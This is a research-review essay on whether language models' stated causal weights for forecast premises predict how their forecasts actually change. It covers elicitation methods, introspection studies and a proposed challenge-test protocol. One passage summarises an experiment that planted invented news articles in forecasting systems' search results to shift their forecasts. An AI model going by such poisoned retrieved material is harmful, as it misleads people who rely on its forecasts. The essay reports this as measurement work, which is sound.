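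In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give sensible conditional probabilities. They took 80 published Bayesian networks, which are graphs with a table of conditional probabilities for each node, and asked eight models to fill in the tables. Asking about each possible state separately and rescaling the answers to total 100% usually worked better than asking for the whole distribution at once. The models without extended reasoning beat a uniform guess, which is a low bar because a uniform guess gives a yes-or-no event a 50% chance whatever the premise, so every weight is zero. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. Using the model's next-word probabilities instead of asking for a number did worse than random guessing.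 All of these models are well over a year old, but the advice to ask for one probability at a time probably still holds.

### What research on people suggests

Researchers have asked people to express their causal beliefs in numbers, words and pictures. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that asking for numbers requires the fewest assumptions about how people think, but that asking about every possible relation may alert people to causal paths they would otherwise have ignored.

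Explaining causes in words is more natural than drawing a graph, but someone then has to turn the explanation into a graph. Andre and colleagues asked people to explain in full sentences why inflation had risen, and two research assistants drew a graph of each answer. When one assistant drew a particular arrow, the other drew it too 77% of the time. Their graphs were identical for 51% of the answers. When one assistant's graph contained an indirect effect, the other's graph matched it only 21% of the time. A tester who extracts a graph from a model's written rationale faces the same problem, even if a second model does the extracting.

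Drawing a graph is quick, but leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than including one, because it rules out any direct influence, while an arrow means only that influence is possible. It's unclear whether people realise this when they draw. In an experiment by Ambuehl and Huang, people spent 100 rounds with a system of three variables, then gave their beliefs both as a list of numbers and as a drawing. The numbers predicted their later choices well, but the drawings predicted neither the choices nor the numbers. In *A Comparison of Methods to Elicit Causal Structure*, Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues (2025) found that people produced more accurate graphs of everyday artefacts by answering counterfactual questions about one link at a time than by drawing the whole graph, although according to the review this result rests on very strong assumptions.

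When someone gives an incomplete account of what causes inflation, the method may have missed part of the belief, or the belief itself may be incomplete. The review leaves this question open for verbal accounts. The same question applies to models, but it is easier to study in them because a tester can try each method in a fresh conversation, unaffected by earlier answers. If ranks, scores and conditional probabilities all show inflation as the most important premise, but the forecast falls by 7 points whichever premise the tester challenges, the form of the question probably doesn't explain the mismatch. If the methods give conflicting results, the model may have no stable weights to report.

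### How accurate stated effect sizes are

In *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) gave models the arrows of a causal graph and asked only for their weights. They used seven published graphs of up to 15 variables, on subjects such as food security, stocks and cachexia (a wasting syndrome). For each variable, the prompt described its direct causes, with their units and ranges. The model then wrote a linear equation in which each coefficient is the change in the variable when one cause rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Yamaoka and colleagues ran each of four models 25 times per graph and compared the coefficients with the published ones.

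No model was reliably best. On a score for ranking effects correctly by size, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.00 on the cachexia graph, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.64, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 0. On the food security graph, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.96 and Gemini 0.50. The three larger models also gave different answers on identical runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so a tester shouldn't rely on a single request for a ranking.

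Yamaoka and colleagues then added a false arrow to the household spending graph, trying four places in turn. Ordering scores mostly fell, but GPT-5.4's errors in the size of the effects roughly halved in three of the four cases. This odd result suggests that its original coefficients weren't based on a stable account of how spending works. Changing the units on the cachexia graph from micromolar to nanomolar, which makes no difference to the biology, also improved some estimates.

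These results probably understate how good the models' estimates are, because the published coefficients come from particular datasets. A model could give reasonable estimates about household spending and still not match the coefficients from one dataset.

### Working out weights from a model's judgements

A tester can also estimate a model's weights without asking for them, by collecting many of its probability judgements and finding the causal strengths that best fit those judgements. Dettki, Wu and Rehder do this in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, which compares more than 20 models with 48 students on 11 tasks. Each task uses a short story about the economy, the weather or society in which either of two independent causes can bring about an effect. The story states whether some of these are present, and the model or student rates how likely one of the others is, from 0 to 100. Some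 tasks involve predicting the effect from the causes, and others involve inferring a cause from the effect. The stories give no base rates, so there are no correct numbers, though some sets of answers are more coherent than others.

The researchers fitted a noisy-OR model to each set of answers, estimating a strength for each cause and a leak. To check the fit, they estimated these values from ten tasks and predicted the eleventh. In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, Dettki reports that these predictions accounted for about 94% of the variation in the students' answers and up to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 28% for the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite when it answered without first reasoning in writing. So the better models' judgements behave as if they came from one stable set of weights, at least in a small puzzle.

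Most models followed the rules of the story more strictly than the students did. Dettki, Wu and Rehder measure this by subtracting the leak from the average causal strength. A score of 1 means each named cause always produces the effect and nothing else does. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to 1, while the students allowed more for unmentioned causes. In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, the models whose answers best fitted the logic of two independent causes had strengths of 0.75 to 0.99 and leaks of at most 0.1. The others had strengths of 0.25 to 0.82 and leaks of 0.15 to 0.62.

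The difference has a large effect on the weights. When the other cause is absent, a cause's weight is its strength multiplied by one minus the leak. A strength of 0.9 and a leak of 0.05 give a weight of 85.5 points, while a strength of 0.5 and a leak of 0.4 give 30. Real forecasts are much messier than these puzzles. If models are just as strict with them, they will overstate how much the outcome depends on the causes they have listed, and the implied updates will be too large. A forecast that moved less than the stated weights imply might then be more sensible than the weights.

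The models' coherence is fairly new and uneven. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) tested four earlier models in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* GPT-4o and Claude explained away one cause when told of the other, but Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5 did not. In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, 27 of 30 models explained away the cause. When the researchers replaced meaningful names with random strings or added irrelevant sentences, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pattern of answers hardly changed, but weaker models' patterns did, especially if they had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

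### A causal graph of the model's own decision

All the graphs so far describe the world, or a model's judgments about it. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to graph how a model gets from a text to its answer. They used Gemini 2 Flash and two open-weight models on three tasks: diagnosing a disease from a patient's description, judging whether a film review is positive, and choosing the better of two replies to a question.

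The method has four phases:

1. The model classifies a set of texts, and its own answers replace the correct ones, since the aim is to explain the model rather than the disease.
2. The model proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, such as sensitivity to light, and notes for each text which diagnoses each concept supports.
3. The model rewrites the texts to change one concept at a time. "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" might become a complaint about a headache that has lasted since morning. A rewrite counts only if the intended concept changes and at most one or two others do. Each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next, which gives the method its chains.
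4. An algorithm searches the enlarged collection for causal structure among the concepts and the final answer.

There is no correct graph to compare the result with, so the researchers checked whether the concepts with arrows into the model's answer could predict that answer. These concepts predicted it with 63% to 84% accuracy, 2 to 8 points better than the average for other sets of concepts. That average is easy to beat because it includes very small sets, but the graph's set was also among the three best at least half the time in every setting. On the diagnosis task, the best accuracy was 67% with three possible diseases, so the concepts failed to predict about a third of the model's diagnoses.

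A counterfactual graph summarises how the model's answers changed when the texts changed, whereas a declared graph is the model's answer to a question about causes. The models often used similar concepts to diagnose disease, but their graphs had different arrows between those concepts. An experimenter might not learn this by asking each model how migraine differs from sinusitis. The counterfactual graph still depends partly on the target model's account of itself, because that model chooses the concepts, judges which diagnosis they support and writes the counterfactual texts. Errors in that account can end up in the graph.

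*LIBERTy* (2026) defines the causal effect of a concept as the change in a model's prediction when the text is changed to what it would have been if the concept, and anything it affects, had been different. To measure this for the rate cut, a tester would rewrite the model's briefing so that inflation was stuck at 4%, adjust whatever else that would have changed, and ask for a new forecast. This would be hard with a forecasting agent that can search the web, because it could look up the real inflation figure.

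Asking for the graph can also change what the tester is trying to measure. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), a model wrote a causal graph and then used it to answer a question. Changing the graph's content changed the answers, and the experimenters ruled out formatting as the cause. Similarly, once the model forecasting a rate cut has written that inflation is the main factor, it may respond more strongly to bad inflation news only because it wrote that. It's therefore better to ask for the weights in one conversation and run the challenges in another.

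Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used this kind of separation to test stated probabilities. They asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. The decision helped predict whether the patient had the condition even when the stated probability was already known, so the models were using information that their stated probabilities left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models, which is encouraging for the use of conditional probabilities elicited from them.

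### Three graphs that can disagree

A model might draw a graph in which falling inflation is the main cause of a rate cut. But the central bank might be focusing more on wages this year, and the model's 62% forecast might come mostly from a market price in its briefing. In that case, the graph the model draws, the graph of what drives the bank's decision and the graph of what drives the model's forecast are all different.

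*Linear-LLM-SCM* and the study by Kumar and colleagues compare a model's stated causal claims with the world. The challenge experiment compares them with what moves the model's answer, so its result doesn't depend on whether the economics is right. To take an example from people, a survey by Binetti and colleagues, described in the review, found that 60% of Americans believe high interest rates cause high inflation and support rate cuts to fight it. This belief is mistaken, but it seems to be a good guide to what they want the central bank to do.

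We have some reason to expect the causal graph that determines a good forecaster's answers to resemble the causal graph of the world. Richens and Everitt proved that any agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, at least implicitly. But a forecaster can do well on ordinary questions by following market prices, without facing that range of changes. The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent can describe its causal model.

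Even if a model could report its reasoning perfectly, its graph of what causes an event would sometimes differ from its graph of what its forecast depends on. Suppose bond yields fall because traders expect a rate cut. The model should raise its forecast of a cut because the fall is good evidence that one is coming, but the fall won't cause the central bank to cut. Bond yields therefore belong in the graph of the forecast, perhaps near the top, but not in the graph of causes. A tester who asks only about causes will miss this premise and may then wonder why the forecast barely responds to news about inflation.

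## Testing key factors against minor ones

Once a tester has the weights a model assigns to its premises, the natural experiment is to challenge a key factor and a minor factor equally hard and compare the two updates. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. A likely place to find it was ICML's July 2026 workshop, *Forecasting as a New Frontier of Intelligence*. None of the roughly 80 titles in a copy of its paper list on checksite.ru mentions such a test, though a paper could include one without mentioning it in the title. Several experiments do contain parts of the design.

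### The nearest experiments

The closest match is a study of people. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) used language models to draw out participants' strong views on an issue, along with a "focal belief" central to each view. Each participant then read an argument against the focal belief, an argument against a relevant belief they hadn't mentioned, or a placebo. The arguments weakened both kinds of belief, and the effect lasted at least a week. But attitudes changed more, and for longer, after an argument against the focal belief, so what people called central did predict what would change their attitudes. The study can't show whether those changes were proportionate, because an attitude isn't a probability and has no implied update.

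The nearest equivalent for language models is a study of choices rather than forecasts. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Freedman and Toni had four fairly small models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option scored low, medium or high on four attributes, such as safety and durability, and the model had to name the attribute that mattered most to its choice. Freedman and Toni also estimated the weight of each attribute by fitting a logistic regression to the model's choices on 400 other problems. On new problems, the fitted weights predicted the model's choice 80% of the time, but the model named the attribute with the largest fitted contribution only 61% of the time.

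Naming one of the four attributes at random would match about 25% of the time. The models did better than that, but by widely varying amounts. GPT-5-mini matched 85% of the time on policies when it reasoned first, while GPT-5-nano matched 37% of the time on software when it didn't. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the regression, which got a fifth of the choices wrong. The models were much better at recognising what didn't matter. When Freedman and Toni replaced the drugs' durability with the symmetry of their packaging, the models named symmetry as most important in 0.3% of cases.

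Another test of GPT-5-mini removed each attribute in turn, or set it to medium for both options, to see whether attributes with larger fitted weights changed the choice more. This is close to a challenge experiment, but it ranks the attributes by their fitted weights instead of their stated ones.

Two forecasting studies start from what models say in advance. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* asks a model to predict its cruxes, the questions its rollouts will disagree on, then compares them with the actual disagreements. The researchers grouped similar cruxes for 59 basketball games and found that 13% of the groups contained both a predicted and an actual crux. Randomly shuffling the labels would have given 39%. For 15 Metaculus questions, the figures were 40% and 71%, though in that test the predicting model hadn't seen the search results the rollouts used.

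This is weaker evidence against stated weights than it looks, because the paper defines a crux by whether rollouts disagree about a premise, not by how much weight they give it. If every rollout assumes that inflation is falling, inflation is not a crux, even if every rollout would cut its forecast sharply if it learned otherwise. The paper acknowledges that its measure can't distinguish missed cruxes that would have moved the forecast from those that wouldn't.

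*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measures how far prediction market prices move, not how far a model revises its own forecast. For each of 293 questions on Polymarket, eight models each named one upcoming event that would be informative about the question, and the researchers recorded how far the market price moved when the event was settled. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment. This tests whether a model can predict what will move traders, whose reasons may differ from the model's.

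Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to such a test. Three other models forecast each question with and without the answer to a crux, and the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes improved their average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. To test whether the models revise their forecasts in proportion to the weights they assign, a researcher would need to ask them how much weight they give each crux and add factors they consider minor.

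Another approach is to have the model predict its own update instead of assigning weights. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) does this with models that read both text and images. It asks what the model would answer without one of the two inputs, then withholds that input. In tests of two of the models with four alternative wordings of the request, the answers changed more than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons. The predictions depended heavily on the prompt. On one dataset, removing a line that described repeating the current answer as normal raised the median predicted change from 10% to 32%. A tester who asks "what would you forecast if inflation weren't falling?" should therefore try several wordings before relying on the answer.

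### A proposed protocol

A full test, which nobody seems to have run, could go like this:

1. Give the model a fixed briefing on the rate decision, without web access, and ask for a forecast. Repeat this in many separate conversations and take the average.
2. In other conversations, ask for the premises, the arrows between them, the probability of each premise, and the chance of a cut with each premise true and false. Pick a key factor and a minor factor that the model considers about equally likely to be true.
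3. Write a challenge to each of the two, matched in strength, length and source.
4. Add one challenge to the briefing and ask for the forecast again, in new conversations that contain neither the earlier forecast nor the weights.
5. In yet more new conversations, add the same challenge to the briefing and ask for the probability of the premise and the two conditional probabilities.

The update is then the difference between two averages, and the model never revises a forecast within a single conversation. This is a little artificial, since people normally challenge a model in the conversation where it made the forecast. But a model that can see its earlier 62% may stick to it to stay consistent, or move away from it to appear responsive. Fresh conversations remove both effects. A tester who cares about ordinary use can also run the same-conversation version and compare the results.

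The last step is to check how much each article lowered the probability of the premise it challenged. Suppose the article about the rent figures lowers the inflation premise only from 70% to 55%, while the article about the speech lowers its premise from 70% to 40%. The implied falls in the forecast are 9 points and 3 points, so their ratio should be three to one rather than six to one.

Asking about the premise that the article did not target is also worthwhile, because the rent article could reasonably lower confidence in both premises if the speech relied on the same inflation figures.

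#### Matching the challenges

The two challenges that introduced the rate-cut example are not a matched pair. One reports a finding by the statistics office, and the other relies on a journalist's interviews. A model might respond more to the first simply because the statistics office is a better source. Both articles should come from the same newspaper and cite the same kind of evidence.

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) planted invented news articles in the material that three forecasting systems searched. The publisher's name made almost no difference to the small models they tested. With one system, the same articles moved forecasts by 21.5 points under the names of major wire services and by 21.2 under the names of obscure sites. Stronger models may be more discerning, so a tester should still keep the source constant. Search rank mattered much more. Forecasts shifted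 by 26 points when a planted article ranked first, and by 8 when the highest-ranked one came seventh or lower. This is another reason to put the challenge directly into a fixed briefing, in the same place every time.

Wording needs the same care. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) measures how models respond to a single sentence, varying how the prompt presents the information and how it asks for the probability. It fixes in advance which way the sentence should move the forecast. Otherwise, a tester can explain away almost any response. The paper notes that earlier work on forecast updating, such as *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), did not control the expected direction.

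A challenge also has to contain something new. Dai and colleagues give the example of a question about whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits, but the charges four days later moved it by only 0.002 bits because traders had mostly allowed for them already. Similarly, an article that repeats doubts already in the briefing will hardly move the forecast, whatever the premise's weight.

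The practical way to match strength is to have several versions of each article written, preferably by someone who doesn't know the weights, and test them in a small trial. The tester keeps the two versions that lower the probability of their premises by about the same amount, then measures both falls again with new samples, because the best-matched pair in a small trial will match partly by chance.

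#### Which forecasters to test

Some forecasting systems already record their factors, so they are convenient to test. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) presents AuditForecast, which starts from a base probability and adjusts it for individual factors. These adjustments improved its Brier scores with all three underlying models tested. *CauProphet* (2026) instructs an agent to write down its variables and arrows, with a reason for each arrow, before its first substantive answer.

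If a program calculates the forecast from the weights, the forecast will follow the weights automatically, so a good result is little evidence of how the language model revises forecasts. *CHAIN*, for instance, gets one probability from the model and calculates another from scored causal paths. Only the model's own probability would be suitable for the test.

### What the controls remove

A challenge both casts doubt on a premise and adds a relevant article to the prompt. To measure the effect of extra articles alone, Lu and Zhang added five articles on the topic of each question that were meant to be balanced. Average forecasts in the three systems rose by 3 to 7 points. The researchers subtracted this shift from the effect of their slanted articles, and a test of stated weights should likewise subtract the effect of a placebo challenge.

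The placebo also needs to sound like an objection. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates messages that supply evidence from messages that only apply pressure, such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" For the rate cut, a suitable placebo would be a long newspaper column claiming, without giving a reason, that people who expect a cut are fooling themselves. A stern article about the bank's press room has the right tone, but the model may dismiss it as off topic and still revise its forecast in response to the column.

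Repeated sampling shows how much forecasts vary by chance. Lu and Zhang ran each system twice on the same questions with no new articles. One system's two forecasts differed by 6 points on average, and 12% of its forecasts crossed the 50% line, even though each forecast was the median of five samples. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) includes a similar rerun of unchanged prompts in its test of removing news articles from a forecaster's briefing.

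Keeping the weights hidden prevents them from influencing the new forecast. Written graphs influenced a model's answers in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*. Even when the model could still see the original premise, 28% of its answers changed to agree with a graph that contradicted that premise, compared with 3% when the experimenters only reordered the contents of the original graph.

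The test is also worth running with the weights visible, as a separate condition. If the forecast falls by 18 points for the key factor and 3 for the minor one when the model can see the weights, but by 12 and 8 when it can't, the model can apply the weights but doesn't do so unprompted. To hide the weights in *CauProphet*, the tester would have to delete the agent's written graph.

Text that supports a premise can be used to detect a model that becomes more pessimistic, or more optimistic, whenever it reads more. An article confirming the inflation figures might raise that premise from 70% to 90%, which implies a rise of 12 points in the forecast. An equally strong article supporting the premise about the speech implies a rise of 2 points. If the forecast falls after both articles, the model was not responding to the content of the challenges when it lowered its forecast earlier.

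In Lu and Zhang's study, articles arguing for "yes" raised one system's forecasts by 21.5 points, while articles arguing for "no" lowered them by only 9.7. Correcting for the placebo, which had raised forecasts by 3.6 points, narrows the gap considerably, to 17.9 against 13.3. By contrast, *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that, for both people and language models, reasons against an answer lowered its plausibility rating more than reasons in favour raised it. Ratings that started high also changed less, so key and minor factors should be compared on the same question, or at least on questions with similar starting forecasts.

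Even with these controls, a model could pass the test because its stated weights and its updates both reflect common knowledge about the economy. Any competent forecaster of central bank decisions would react more to news about inflation than to news about a speech. To check for this, a tester can find premises that two models weight differently and see whether each model's weights predict its own updates better than the other model's weights do. On the related task of predicting disagreements between rollouts, *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* found that models had at most a marginal advantage in predicting their own.

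### Four measures and a worked case

Suppose the challenges lower each premise from 70% to 40%, as planned. The formula given earlier implies that the forecast should fall by 18 points for inflation and 3 for the speech. The observed falls are 12 points for inflation and 8 for the speech.

The simplest measure is how often the forecast moves in the right direction, which it does both times here. If the challenge is to a premise that counts against a cut, such as rapid wage growth, the forecast should rise.

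Rank correlation compares the order of the observed updates with the order of the implied ones. It ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. The rate-cut case scores 1, but this is weak evidence of a match because the only possible scores with two premises are 1 and −1. The measure becomes useful with six or seven premises. It is also the only one of the four measures that works well when a model has given ranks instead of probabilities.

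The key-to-minor ratio is 12 to 8, or 1.5, when it should be 6. The model overreacted to the speech and underreacted to inflation. Someone who checked only the direction and order of the revisions would have found no error.

The slope of observed updates on implied updates gives a fuller description. Plotting the two cases and drawing a line through them gives

observed fall = 7.2 + 0.27 × implied fall

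A perfectly proportionate model would have a slope of 1 and a constant of 0. The line here fits a model that lowers its forecast by about 7 points in response to any objection, and then by only about a quarter of what its weights imply. (Forcing the line through zero would give a slope of 0.72 and hide this completely.) Two points can't establish that this is what happened, since a line always fits two points. But the placebo can, because it measures the general reaction directly:

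| Fall after the placebo | Inflation fall minus placebo | Speech fall minus placebo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 4 points | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 points | 5 | 1 | 5 |

If the placebo fall were 7.2 points, subtracting it from the observed falls of 12 and 8 would give a ratio of exactly 6. The same observations could therefore come from a model whose stated weights are a very poor guide to its updates, or from one that updates in exact proportion to its weights but also lowers its forecast after any objection. Researchers could not distinguish these explanations without a placebo.

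The subtraction assumes that the general reaction and the response to the evidence add together. This assumption may be wrong if, for example, a model is swayed by tone only when it finds no evidence to consider. Comparing mild and forceful versions of the same challenge would help test it.

Ratios are unstable when the minor factor's effect is close to zero. If the speech fall happened to come out at 0.5 points instead of 3, a correct inflation fall of 18 would produce a ratio of 36. It is better to average the updates before dividing, or to rely on the slope. However, errors in the implied updates flatten the slope. If a quarter of the variation in the implied updates is noise, a perfectly proportionate model will appear to have a slope of 0.75. The tester therefore needs to sample the premises' probabilities and the conditional probabilities repeatedly, as well as the forecasts.

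### How many samples the test needs

Suppose that single forecasts of the rate cut, made from the same briefing, have a standard deviation of 8 points. Call each condition an arm, so that one arm has no new text, one has the placebo, and one has each challenge. With n forecasts in each arm, the standard error of the difference between two arms' averages is

8 × √(2/n)

A cautious tester might count a shift as real only if it is at least three standard errors from zero, which happens by chance about once in 370 comparisons. For the speech, the implied fall is 3 points, so the standard error must be no more than 1 point. That takes 128 forecasts in each arm. Larger shifts need far fewer:

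| Shift in the forecast | Forecasts needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 18 points | 4 |
| 12 points | 8 |
| 8 points | 18 |
| 3 points | 128 |

A researcher who runs ten forecasts per arm will therefore easily detect a proper response to the inflation challenge but will probably miss one to the speech challenge, so it would look as if the model ignored the speech.

Even 128 forecasts per arm is on the low side, because if the true fall is exactly 3 points, the measured fall will be below 3 and miss the threshold half the time. Raising the chance of success to about 84% takes 228 per arm. If the standard deviation were 3 points, roughly what Murphy found for the more stable models, 18 per arm would be enough instead of 128.

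The ratio is even harder to estimate precisely. With 128 forecasts per arm, a 3-point fall for the speech has a margin of error (two standard errors) of 2 points either way, so it could be anywhere from 1 to 5 points. Dividing an 18-point fall for inflation by those values gives a ratio between 3.6 and 18. Hundreds of forecasts on one question could therefore still be too few to distinguish a ratio of 4 from a ratio of 10.

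FutureSearch charged $8 for its forecast about respiratory infections. At that price, four arms of 128 forecasts each would cost about $4,100 for a single question. A plain model with a fixed briefing should be much cheaper. The tester can also spread the forecasts over many questions, such as 32 questions with four forecasts per arm on each. The average would have the same sampling error as 128 forecasts on one question, plus some extra because the true effects differ between questions. But the result would be evidence about the model's forecasting in general, rather than only its forecasts about one central bank.

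Large failures take fewer forecasts to detect. In the worked case, the forecast should fall 15 points more in the inflation arm than in the speech arm, but it falls only 4 points more. Twenty forecasts in each of these two challenge arms would give about a 90% chance of showing that the gap is too small. To find out whether a general reaction to objections explains the speech result, the tester compares the speech arm with the placebo arm. The expected difference is 8 points if the placebo has no effect and 0.8 points if it lowers the forecast by 7.2 points. About 40 forecasts per arm would usually be enough to distinguish these two cases.

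## The view that stated weights are informative self-reports

Nobody seems to have run the full challenge test on forecasts, so the evidence for stated weights comes from studies of simpler decisions. In these studies, researchers can measure how much each factor affects a model's decisions and compare that with the weights the model reports. Most of the results are well above chance but far from perfect.

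### Models with known weights

The best-controlled evidence comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented 100 shoppers, each of whom always chose between items of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. They gave each shopper a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the shopper picked the option with the higher weighted total. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each shopper, without mentioning the weights in the examples.

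To check that the models had learned the intended weights, the researchers gave them 50 new decisions per shopper and estimated which weights best explained the models' choices. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In separate conversations, the models considered further choices but reported only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. These reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

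A model could seem to know its own weights by using common sense. Most people like high ceilings, so it could guess that it gives them a large positive weight. Random weights mostly prevent this, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. But the fine-tuning was imperfect, and any ordinary preference that remained would have influenced both the choices and the guesses. Plunkett and colleagues therefore asked the original models, without fine-tuning, the same questions. The original models' reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so nearly all of the fine-tuned models' accuracy came from something they had learned from the examples. They also couldn't have inferred their weights by rereading their choices, because they made the choices and reported the weights in separate conversations.

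If the weights were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the reports rank two randomly chosen factors correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That would help someone decide which premise to check first, but it would not be reliable.

However, these weights can be positive or negative, so a model can score well largely by getting the direction of a preference right. With weights spread evenly from −100 to 100, a model that got the direction right 81% of the time but had no information about size would also score 0.54. In the rate-cut example, any model can get the direction right, because falling inflation clearly makes a cut more likely. It is harder to estimate how much more inflation matters than the speech. The result is therefore good evidence that models' stated weights contain some information about their actual weights, but weaker evidence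 that the stated sizes are accurate.

### What training on accurate reports added

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report their weights more accurately. They used the correct weights for 50 shoppers as example answers, tested the models on the other 50, and then swapped the two halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation researchers have found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

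The improvement carried over to preferences that nobody had trained into the models. The researchers added choices for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and let the models decide as they normally would. Before training on reports, the correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. Afterwards, it was 0.71 and 0.70.

This part of the study is closest to ordinary forecasting, since a forecaster's weights aren't normally random numbers that somebody trained into it. But common sense is also hardest to rule out as an explanation here. A model that assumes most people care about sugar will choose cereal accordingly and also report a large weight for sugar, whether or not it has any access to its own decision process. The new decisions also had the same format as the old ones, with five listed attributes, so the study can't show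 whether the training helps with other kinds of reasoning.

Training on correct reports can also make a model's reports accurate without making them depend on what they describe. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to report the activity of a single neuron in their own networks. The models became accurate on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learnt to predict the neuron's activity from other signals that usually accompany it. Including overwritten values in the training largely fixed the problem. A model trained to report its forecasting weights might likewise learn which factors usually matter in forecasts, and report those even when its own forecast depended on something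 else.

### Replications on newer models

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the first experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learnt to make the right choices, but only the largest learnt to report its new weights accurately. After training, the reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their choices, and it is unclear why. Of the two newer Gemma 4 models tested, again only the larger gave accurate reports, and only with some training settings.

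Even in the largest Qwen model, accurate reports came late. After 1,000 training steps, its choices already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore act on its weights before it can report them accurately, so good forecasts don't guarantee good stated weights. When the researchers let the same model reason in writing before it answered, however, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. This was a single run, but it is relevant because forecasting systems almost always reason in writing.

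The researchers also estimated which layers of the network mattered most for choosing and for reporting. In models that reported accurately, both tasks relied most on layer 38 of 64. In models that didn't, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. This suggests that the accurate reports came from the same stored preferences as the choices, rather than from a separately learnt description. The two groups overlapped too much for the method to show whether an individual model reported accurately.

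None of this shows that a model observes its own decision while making it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) credits *Self-Interpretability* with strong controls but points out that the models in that study may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves, a possibility *Self-Interpretability* also raises. Stored knowledge of a weight, if correct, is as useful for predicting updates as direct observation. But the fine-tuned models had seen thousands of examples of the preferences they reported, whereas a model forecasting a rate cut forms at least some of its weights from a briefing it has just read and has had no chance to store those weights.

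### When the stated reason and the choices disagree

Freedman and Toni studied preferences that the models already had. Their 61% match between named and fitted attributes is a harsh measure when two attributes contribute almost equally, because naming the runner-up counts as a miss. The named attribute was wrong 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two were closest together, but only 11% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart. This is encouraging for a test that compares premises with weights as far apart as 60 and 10 points.

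In the removal test on GPT-5-mini's choices between drugs, interfering with attributes that had larger fitted weights changed the model's choices more often, and also changed more often which attribute it named. The order of the fitted weights matched the order of the effects on choices perfectly in a second setting and fairly closely (rank correlation 0.8) in a third.

The change in stated reasons is weaker evidence than the change in choices, because a model can hardly name an attribute it is no longer shown. Removing the attribute it usually names will therefore change the stated reason almost automatically.

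The most informative cases are the 314 in which the attribute the model named was not the one with the largest fitted contribution. Here is how often the choice changed:

| Intervention | On the attribute with the largest fitted contribution | On the attribute the model named |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from both options | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

A sceptic can say that when the model's account conflicts with its behaviour, the behaviour is a much better guide. These are also the cases where asking the model could have told us something its past choices didn't, and its answers mostly named the less influential attribute.

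A defender of stated weights can reply that the table includes only cases where the report did not name the main attribute, so it can't show how useful reports are in general. The comparison also favours the fitted weights a little, because they came from 4,800 responses in each setting, whereas the stated reason came from a single answer. Someone reading one forecast doesn't have thousands of similar forecasts to analyse. The named attribute also mattered, since removing it changed more than a third of the choices.

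That last point is weaker than it looks because the models' choices were unstable anyway. When the researchers reordered the attributes, swapped the options or simply asked again, two answers to the same problem differed about 27% of the time. The removal tests kept the wording fixed, so they should contain less noise than that. But without knowing how often the choice changes when one of the other two attributes is removed, we can't tell how much of the 36% is due to removing the named one. This table favours the sceptic, although the 11% error rate in clear-cut cases favours the defender.

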